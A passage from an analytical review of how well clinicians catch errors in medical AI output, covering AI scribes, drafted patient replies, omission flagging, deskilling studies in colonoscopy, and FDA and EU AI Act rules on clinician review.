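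Unaided clinicians seem to find far fewer errors than automated reviewers. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint by Bergman and colleagues, *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes* (2026), which evaluated one AI scribe on 385 simulated consultations. All its authors are affiliated with the scribe's vendor. Unaided clinicians found an error in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found one in 24.4%.

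If the automated reviewer was always right, clinicians overlooked the errors in about three-quarters of the faulty notes. But its 24.4% figure depends on someone's choice of what counts as an error, and the reviewer may flag reasonable inferences or miss real errors. In a preprint from another vendor, the share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as errors.

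In another study by Bergman's group, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so asking more clinicians doesn't settle which flags are correct either. The gap between 6.2% and 24.4% therefore includes both errors that clinicians missed and flags they would have dismissed. Researchers could separate the two by planting known errors in the notes.

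### Drafted replies to patients

In a controlled study, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch, by editing a GPT-4o draft or by telling the model what to change. When they could edit a draft directly, they changed only 34 of 144 drafts (23.6%).

The researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, so the study did not measure how often surgeons catch them, and the surgeons may have checked the 110 drafts they left unedited. Other surgeons, who did not know how the answers had been written, rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of those based on an edited draft. For these routine questions, accepting most drafts was probably reasonable.

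The surgeons caught some serious errors. One corrected a draft that told patients no needle goes into the eye during surgery. But they also let through advice they disagreed with. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". This is mild automation bias, and a count of factual errors would miss it.

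Questions from a doctor's own patients are harder to answer well, since a good reply may depend on the chart. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) tested an LLM-based checker on drafts for real messages. The checker flagged 0.69 errors per draft overall and 0.27 per draft among those that clinicians used, though some of the flags were false alarms. The rate may be lower among used drafts because clinicians recognised and avoided the worse ones, or because the model wrote better drafts for easy messages, which clinicians were also more willing to answer with a draft.

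Omissions are hard to catch here too. If a patient asks about a repeat prescription and also mentions dizziness, a draft that addresses only the prescription may seem complete. The paper notes that busy clinicians would have to look beyond the message and apply their own checklist to notice what was missing.

Clinicians have been more cautious in live use than the Indian surgeons were. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. The time savings were inconsistent. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* describes an analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts could add editing work.

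### Flags for what a summary leaves out

Software can make a summary's omissions visible by highlighting them in the source. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a system that scores every source sentence for how important it is and how likely the summary is to have left it out, then highlights those that score above a threshold on both. The researchers set the thresholds on a sample of documents so that, on average, no more than 15% of the true omissions go unhighlighted, with 95% confidence. The guarantee applies only to documents similar to the sample, and GPT-5 decided which omissions counted as true.

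To meet this target, the system had to highlight 29.3% of the sentences in transcripts of clinic visits and 62.0% in hospital records. In records for discharge summaries, the longest set, it had to highlight 65.7%, and highlighting is little help to a clinician who must reread two-thirds of the chart.

Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper tested an earlier version in 75 reviews, 37 with flags and 38 without. In each review, they read the source and the summary, highlighted important missing content and edited the summary.

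| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% comes partly from the measure, which counts an omission as covered if CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 points, which could be due to chance (one-sided P = 0.08). The edited summaries don't seem to have ended up more complete either. In the 70 that GPT-5 relabelled, editing had reduced omissions by about 12 points in both groups.

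The clinicians had about 25 flags to check per review, and only 17.7% of these marked a true omission according to GPT-5's labels. By the same labels, 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights were correct. Every percentage in the table depends on these labels, and with agreement this low, they may not match what clinicians consider important.

The flags did not appear to make the clinicians search less carefully elsewhere. CARE failed to flag 43.3% of the omissions, and the clinicians found roughly half of those (22.3 of the 43.3 percentage points), about the same share as they found without any flags. The mammography readers, by contrast, missed many more cancers when the AI left them unmarked. But the three clinicians had helped to develop the system and knew that it misses things, and clinicians who use it every day may come to trust it more. The three also differed widely, finding 70%,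 63% and 20% of the omissions without flags.

### When full checking removes the saving

Suppose that a clinician needs 8 minutes to write a note by hand, but only 3 minutes to skim, correct and sign a draft. The draft saves 5 minutes. If the clinician also checks it against the source, the remaining saving is:

net saving = 5 minutes − (sentences in the source × time to check each one)

Without flags, the clinicians in the CARE study took 8.4 seconds to check each source sentence. At that speed, checking about 36 sentences takes as long as the 5 minutes saved by using a draft. The clinic transcripts in the study averaged 52 sentences, so a full check would take 7.3 minutes, and the clinician would spend 2.3 minutes more than if they had written the note by hand. The hospital records averaged 115 sentences, which would take 16 minutes to check, and the records for the longest discharge summaries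 averaged 359, which would take 50 minutes.

The 8.4 seconds per sentence include highlighting and editing, so plain checking should be faster. The clinician would have to check a sentence every 5.8 seconds to break even on the average clinic transcript. But 3 minutes may be too little for the first pass. *For the record* reports a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note in simulations, which would cut the saving to 3.5 minutes and the break-even point to 25 sentences. If the clinician has only the recording, replaying a 15-minute consultation at normal speed takes three times as long as the 5 minutes the draft saved.

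A full check is more worth the time when errors are more common. If 31.3% of notes contain an error, as in the census, and the check catches them all, a clinician spends about 23 minutes checking for each faulty note found. If only 6.2% do, as unaided clinicians reported in the vendor's preprint, it would take nearly two hours.

The times in the Indian study show the same trade-off for messages. The surgeons took 52.0 seconds to write an answer from scratch and an average of 27.9 seconds when they started from an editable draft. But drafts they changed took 50.2 seconds, so unedited ones must have taken about 21 seconds. Almost all the time saved therefore came from messages they didn't edit. The questions were general and didn't require looking at a patient's record. In a real inbox, a doctor who spent more than 24 seconds per message opening and reading the chart would be slower with the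 drafts than without them.

Clinicians can keep some of the time saved by checking only part of a note. Fox and colleagues suggest concentrating on medicines and allergies, the patient's identity, examinations, the diagnosis, and plans recorded as already carried out. Checking ten such statements at 8.4 seconds each would take 1.4 minutes, leaving 3.6 of the 5 minutes saved. The list is based on errors the scribes made, but the census did not measure whether clinicians who follow it catch more of them.

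## Whether clinicians lose skills they stop practising

To check an AI's output, a clinician has to be able to do at least part of the task alone. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. If regular use of an AI tool deskills clinicians in that task, their checks get weaker over the years, even if the tool and the rules for reviewing it stay the same.

Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses in a 2026 US survey were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI. The market research firm Ipsos questioned 355 clinicians for the survey, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*. Wolters Kluwer sells AI decision support itself, Healthcare Dive notes. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 70% of physicians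 were very or somewhat concerned about the skills of today's students and residents, according to EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*.

These answers are opinions about a risk, and they don't show that anyone has lost a skill. Clinicians also have trouble noticing their own loss of skill, because a doctor who no longer spots a certain kind of polyp is unaware of the ones they miss. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 74% of clinicians named deskilling as one of the greatest risks of over-reliance, while 73% felt somewhat or very confident that they could judge an AI's answer without consulting an outside source. At least 47% must have held both views.

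### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that AI deskills clinicians may mean any of three things:

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Performance drops when the AI is off | Clinicians who have used the AI do worse without it than similar clinicians who never had it |
| The underlying skill has decayed | The drop persists even when clinicians try their best, and shrinks only with renewed practice |
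| The decay makes the AI's errors harder to catch | On cases the AI gets wrong, clinicians catch fewer errors after long exposure, because they can no longer do those cases unaided |

Performance can drop even when a skill has not decayed. A driver used to a parking sensor may hit a post on his first day in a car without one because he was waiting for the beep. He still knows how to park, and will probably do it properly the next day.

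Clinicians can lose skill without getting worse at catching the AI's errors. If the AI always marks small, typical polyps, an endoscopist who gets worse at finding them will still catch as many of the AI's errors as before. The endoscopist will catch fewer only if they get worse at finding the polyps that the AI misses.

*Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of deskilling, in which skills fade through disuse, AI distorts clinicians' judgment, or the physician's role shrinks to approving the machine's output. The distinction matters because more practice should restore a faded skill but may do little for a clinician who trusts the machine too much.

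### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-marking AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the tool.

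The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They performed 1,443 of the procedures in the study without AI:

| | Before AI, unaided | After AI, unaided | After AI, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The endoscopists found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients, compared with about 184 expected at the earlier rate. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89).

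The missing adenomas were probably the less dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a loss that matters to patients.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. Reduced attention and effort would explain a drop in performance without any loss of skill.

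The endoscopists also still did 47% of their procedures without AI after its introduction. With that much practice, skills built up over decades are unlikely to decay in three months.

### Objections to the study

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed in between. The later patients were slightly younger (a median of 59 instead of 62), which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, and the result barely changed. They were less able to account for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.

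Workload is harder to rule out as an explanation. The centres did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The researchers acknowledge this as a possible confounder. They also had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the endoscopists were hurrying. Since the study counted only diagnostic procedures, and screening ones stopped, total workload may have grown less than the number of eligible colonoscopies did. But the suspension may have changed which patients came, and people from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas.

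The detection rate with AI on suggests that something affected all procedures. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the endoscopists had only become careless on days without AI, their rate with it should have been around 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than their original unaided rate of 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients, a general rush, or a loss of skill that persists when the AI is on would lower both rates. The AI may also have added little in these clinics, as many observational studies have found elsewhere.

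The system turned the AI on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients and leave easier or healthier ones in the unaided group. They did know whether it was on, and this may have affected how hard they looked.

The researchers kept the window to three months so that the endoscopists' skills would have little time to change for other reasons. But a short window makes the result more sensitive to seasonal variation, which Sánchez lists among the possible explanations, and it can't show whether the loss would grow, level off or disappear.

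The fall was also very uneven. The published totals give these rates for the four centres:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, unaided | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell the most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result is followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing has changed. Regression can explain why the rate fell more at centre 3 than at centre 2, but it does not explain well why rates fell at all four centres, because those that started low should have tended to rise.

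The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women accounted for about two-thirds of the detections lost relative to each group's earlier rate. With so few doctors, this is weak evidence of a difference between the sexes, but it means the overall result depends heavily on five people.

### Whether the endoscopists moved their attention elsewhere

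In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. If a tool reliably detects polyps, endoscopists may watch each frame less closely and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall, including its blind spots, and on deciding what to do about what they find. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

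The Polish data can't confirm reallocation. If it occurred, some other part of the examination should have improved, but the study didn't measure how well endoscopists exposed the bowel wall. The steady rate of advanced adenomas is consistent with reallocation, but also with an ordinary lapse of attention that affects only small growths.

Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, concerns sessile serrated lesions, the type of growth that matters most for catching errors. These flat, pale growths can also turn into cancer, and AI seems to help less with them than with adenomas, so endoscopists have to find more of them unaided. The Polish study left these lesions out of its detection rate, so it can't show whether the endoscopists became worse at finding them. In reply, the researchers who ran the study accept that the loss could be larger for serrated lesions, because finding them takes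 more mental effort, and describe the whole study as a way of generating hypotheses.

### Results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. Mori also worked on the Polish study. In the trial, thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

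| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The odds ratio for the phase after AI compared with the phase before it was 0.93 in the experienced group (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall of about five points, so the trial doesn't exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Five of the 13 endoscopists improved, six got worse and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance alone would produce.

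Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish results to timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. The loss may therefore disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. If so, they had developed a habit of waiting for the AI's marks, and their underlying skill was intact.

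Two other explanations are plausible. The Norwegian trial counted only polyps that the endoscopist judged to be at least 5 mm across, so it could easily have missed a loss confined to smaller adenomas. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests that they hardly relied on it and so had little reason to lose skill. Neither study had a group of endoscopists who worked over the same period without ever using AI.

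In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so the researchers could match 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed continued to improve in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unaided detection did not decline.

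A published response, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), disputes that the data are reassuring. It notes that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, and suggests that AI distracts them with trivial growths, which would be a serious harm. A difference between the patients seems a more likely explanation, because invasive cancers are usually easier to see than small polyps, the study did not randomise patients, and matching can only balance recorded characteristics. If sicker patients went to the rooms without AI, unaided detection would look better than it was. This would hide a decline in skill only if the imbalance grew over the three years.

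Sánchez's search found only one direct piece of evidence of deskilling, the Polish study, and another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the colonoscopy studies inconsistent. The Polish and Norwegian results may conflict less than they seem to. Both could occur if experienced endoscopists search less closely for small growths while AI is part of their routine, then recover once it is gone. The Japanese result doesn't fit this pattern, because AI stayed in half of the rooms for all three years and unaided detection did not decline. So the evidence that performance drops when the AI is off is mixed, and there is much less evidence that clinicians lose the skill itself.

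### What a sound study would measure

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the idea of deskilling an exact definition. Their skilling effect compares two groups of clinicians at the same moment:

skilling effect = average result of clinicians who have always had the AI until now, when they lose it − average result of clinicians who have never had it

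A negative skilling effect means deskilling, and a positive one means that clinicians learned something lasting from using the AI. The Polish figure of −6.0 points compares the endoscopists with themselves three months earlier, so it is not a true skilling effect. Measuring one requires a comparison with other endoscopists who worked without AI in the same winter, after the same suspension of screening.

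To measure skill loss, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that randomly assigns each clinician to one of several schedules. Some clinicians always have the AI and some never do. Others gain it partway through the trial and the rest lose it partway through, at times that vary between clinicians. Wang and Baiocchi call this design a stepped double wedge because a chart of who has the AI shows one set of steps going up and another going down.

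The same trial can measure habituation by comparing clinicians who have had the AI all along with clinicians who are using it for the first time, while both groups have the AI on. If researchers looked only at cases in which the AI is wrong, this comparison would show whether long use makes clinicians less likely to catch its errors. If it does, the cause could still be growing trust rather than lost skill, so researchers would also need clinicians' unaided results on the same kinds of cases.

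The skilling effect has a similar limit, since it is measured just as the AI is withdrawn, when clinicians may do badly simply because they are surprised. But in this design, clinicians who lose the AI work without it until the trial ends, so their later results would show whether they recover within days, as we would expect if the cause were habit, or only after long practice.

Trials that switch the AI on and off for the same clinician from one patient or day to the next can't measure deskilling, because every unaided result comes from somebody who is also using the AI. They can also make deskilling look like a benefit of AI. If exposure lowered the unaided detection rate from 28% to 22% and left the rate with AI at 28%, such a trial would show a six-point gain from AI, although patients were no better off than before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has exaggerated the benefit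 in some of the randomised colonoscopy trials. In their own data, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which is higher than the unaided rate in the same period (22.4%) but lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced (28.4%).

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use. With five time points, their own design has ten different schedules, so the 19 Polish endoscopists would have provided fewer than two per schedule. The design also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, which is hard to guarantee when the vendor regularly updates the product.

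### Trainees who start with AI

If a tool does the work from the start, a trainee may never acquire the skill that an experienced clinician could lose. This is called never-skilling. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI in general, but in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* they regard never-skilling as a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling. Never-skilling is also harder to detect. Researchers can compare an experienced endoscopist's detection rate with an earlier one, but a trainee has no earlier rate, so they need a second group who learn without the tool.

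Mis-skilling means learning the tool's errors as if they were correct. A resident whose AI regularly labels a certain kind of harmless shadow suspicious may come to see such shadows as suspicious even without the AI. Mis-skilling would be evident if trainees who had used the AI made its characteristic mistakes with it off, and did so more often than trainees who had never used it. Such trainees would be very poor at catching the AI's errors because they would make the same ones.

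Direct studies mostly measure how trainees respond to AI while they are using it. In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for the other 94. The weakest students gained most, though they had the most room to improve.

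Students whose answers improved and students whose answers got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose answers didn't change. Hayden and colleagues infer that students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student who changed an answer after reading the AI's would naturally call it influential, whether the change was right or wrong. The 26 students whose answers got worse are stronger evidence of over-reliance, although some may have changed their answers only because they ranked the diagnoses twice. The exercise had no later test without AI, so it doesn't show whether anyone learned.

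In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, many radiology residents put mammograms in the right BI-RADS category even when an AI's risk estimate was wrong. But in 19.4% of those cases, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. Assessing only their categories would have missed most of this deference.

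Performance with a tool can also hide how little somebody has learned. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill closest to catching an AI's mistakes. A single software task may not represent medical training, but medical studies could easily copy the design by testing trainees after the tool is removed.

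There is currently more evidence about how much students use AI than about how it affects them. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* describes an Austrian study in which 80% of 438 students had used AI for their studies or assignments. It warns against treating such figures as evidence of dependence or impaired reasoning.

### Whether AI can teach

AI could also be a good teaching tool. A polyp detector gives feedback on every stretch of bowel, while a supervisor may be present for only some procedures. Trainees who look first and then see the AI's marks can find out at once what they overlooked. Oettl and colleagues argue that clinicians learn a little each time they review, confirm or override a suggestion.

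Oettl and colleagues' main example is a study of radiology residents who scored lung disease on chest X-rays. Residents with AI made significantly fewer scoring errors and agreed with each other 22% more. As Oettl and colleagues describe it, the residents' work improved while they were using the AI, so the result may show only that the AI was good at scoring. Similarly, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* reports that most of the weaker medical students wrote higher-scoring examination notes when an AI scribe helped. Ten of the 47 students recognised that the scribe might make it harder for them to learn to write a good note.

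The Norwegian trial is a better test because it measured the inexperienced endoscopists again after the AI was removed. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. In a model that allowed for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), which suggests little lasting change. The three endoscopists with the lowest initial rates did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average and made the gain look more lasting. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to persist.

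This result doesn't settle the question. The analysis did not adjust for differences between the patients, who were older in the last phase and more often had symptoms. The phases also spanned about a year and a half on average, and ordinary practice should have improved the trainees' skills in that time, so unchanged results could hide a small loss of skill. All seven trainees had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so it didn't test what happens to people who learn with AI from the first day.

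The Japanese endoscopists who kept improving without AI may have learned from the marks they saw in the other rooms, or from three more years of practice. Whether clinicians learn from AI probably depends on when they see its output. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but they had presumably learned largely by reading images unaided. If that practice protected them, trainees who always see the AI's answer first may not develop the same resistance however long they work.

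### Which skills can safely lapse

Some skills are not worth preserving. Oettl and colleagues compare AI with the calculator, which freed mathematicians from routine arithmetic to work on harder problems. Lenharo notes that satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their way. Most of them accept this loss in return for the convenience. On this view, a fall in unaided polyp detection is a problem only if endoscopists often have to work without AI. If every endoscopy room has a reliable detector, the time they would spend maintaining the old skill might be better spent elsewhere.

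Medical AI differs from a calculator in that hospitals count on clinicians to catch its mistakes. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so nobody needs to check its answers by hand. For patient safety, deskilling seems to matter more while a machine still needs supervision, because the clinician's skill is then part of the safety system. Once the machine is accurate enough to work alone, that skill matters mainly as a backup. Oettl and colleagues argue the opposite, that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when a machine performs a task entirely on its own.

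Skills can matter even when clinicians need them only as a backup. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. If radiologists lost skills in the same way, a hospital whose software failed couldn't wait for them to relearn their job.

A skill can also lose its value because medicine changes. Germenis argues that genetic and computational methods are regrouping patients across the old diagnoses, so a physician may retain a skill that no longer applies. A hospital that tests its clinicians only on traditional cases without AI would not notice this.

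Supervising an AI tool exercises only some of the skills that the tool replaces. Endoscopists who work with AI get plenty of practice at dismissing false marks, which requires recognising a harmless fold when looking straight at it. But the AI takes over the work of searching the whole bowel wall without a prompt, so that skill is the most likely to fade, and endoscopists need it to find polyps that the AI has left unmarked. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule some practice with it off. Such an audit would measure error-catching better if it also counted the lesions that AI tends to miss, such as serrated ones, because an endoscopist can keep a respectable overall detection rate while getting worse at finding those.

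## How developers and regulators count on clinicians to catch errors

For most clinical AI tools, developers and regulators assume that clinicians will catch errors, but they seldom quantify this assumption. The developer of a polyp detector, for example, counts on endoscopists to find the polyps it leaves unmarked. If endoscopists get worse at finding them, the detector becomes less safe even though nobody has changed it.

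### Where clinician review enters the safety argument

A developer has to explain why a product that makes mistakes is still safe enough to use. The explanation starts with the intended use, a formal statement of what the product is for, who should use it and for which patients. Regulators assess the product against this statement. Software that diagnoses pneumonia by itself has to be right nearly all the time, but the same model could be allowed to be wrong more often if it only suggested diagnoses for a doctor to consider, because the doctor's judgment would be part of the intended use.

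Terms of service commonly reflect the same assumption by warning that the output can be wrong and making the user responsible for checking it. Such a clause doesn't give anyone the time or source data to do the checking. In the London case, the tool's regulatory class called for review by a clinician, but a medical summariser did the review.

The assumption that clinicians will catch errors matters most in the risk analysis, where the developer lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, and adds measures to reduce it. For an AI scribe, one entry might be a wrong drug dose in the note, with "clinician reviews the note before signing" as the measure. To judge the remaining risk, the developer has to assume how often clinicians will catch the error, even if nobody writes that rate down. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical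 devices, developers should first try to design the hazard out, then add protections such as alarms, and only then rely on information and training for users, which includes instructions to check the output.

After release, developers monitor complaints, incident reports and usage data, such as how often clinicians edit or reject an output. All of these also depend on clinicians, because an error that nobody notices produces no complaint and no edit.

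### The US exemption for advice that clinicians can check

In the United States, the possibility of clinician review can decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product at all. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease would normally count as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on how it interprets them. In simplified form, the criteria are:

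1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

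The first criterion keeps the mammography and colonoscopy systems under FDA regulation. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. Tools that work only on text, including many built on LLMs, can meet the first criterion, so whether the FDA regulates them depends largely on the fourth.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and what is known and unknown about the individual patient. One of the agency's examples of software that does not meet the criterion is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA would regulate it as a device because the clinician cannot tell which information from the record it used, how representative the test data were,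 or which factors led to the recommendation. This holds even though the developer trained the tool on 100,000 cases from ten sites, the decision is not urgent, and the clinician has enough time and training to assess the studies behind it.

This standard is demanding about what a clinician must be able to find out, but a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians check anything. The FDA notes only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". It expects more from software it regulates as a device. *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-Enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) describes a January 2025 draft guidance for such software, with detailed recommendations on risks in use, interface design and validation testing. A developer whose product is exempt because clinicians can check it therefore has less need to show that they do. The FDA's rules on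 reporting device malfunctions don't cover exempt software either.

Software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction normally fails the third criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a diagnostic tool that shows several possible diagnoses or, when the alternatives are highly improbable, just one. In practice, the software would determine when the alternatives are that improbable. If it is wrong, the clinician sees a single diagnosis when a list might have prompted a second thought. FDA's safeguard in this example is that the clinician should review, revise and finalise the output.

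### Urgent decisions

The FDA reasons in its guidance that automation bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has no time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the fourth criterion, however well the developer explains it. The FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements for a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still regulates the same tool if the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

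The FDA issued this revision of the guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but kept the agency's overall approach, according to another law firm, Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to remove leftover wording. Covington notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

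Experiments support the FDA's reasoning only in part. In the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown made experts rely on the AI only slightly more. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and still followed many of the planted errors. Clinicians need time to check a tool's output properly but may not do so even when they have it, so a rule that treats unhurried decisions as checkable will let through many tools whose errors clinicians miss. The line between time-critical and other decisions is also hard to apply in ordinary practice. A Kenyan clinician with 11 minutes for a whole consultation may not be making a time-critical decision in the FDA's sense, but has no time to read a validation study.

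Language models do not fit the fourth criterion well. A model can cite a guideline that the clinician can read, but the reasons it gives are generated text and may not be what led to the answer. The FDA also wants recommendations to rest on information from well-understood and accepted sources, which is hard to show for a model trained on a vast mixture of text. A tool that retrieves passages from named guidelines can meet this requirement more easily. Clinicians can also ask a chatbot anything, from a question about next year's screening to one about a patient who is deteriorating. The guidance, which is not legally binding, lists AI among the methods a developer may have used but does not address these problems.

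### The European duty to make oversight possible

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of that duty. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

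The developer can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. For example, a diagnostic tool might display the source text beside its summary, and the hospital might have a rule about who may sign off the output.

The duty concerning automation bias is weak if it requires only awareness. A warning on the screen could make users aware of the bias without helping them catch more errors. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating an LLM's output critically, and planted errors still misled many of them. But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of that, such as a test with planted errors. The article sets no minimum catch rate, so much will depend on the technical standards for compliance.

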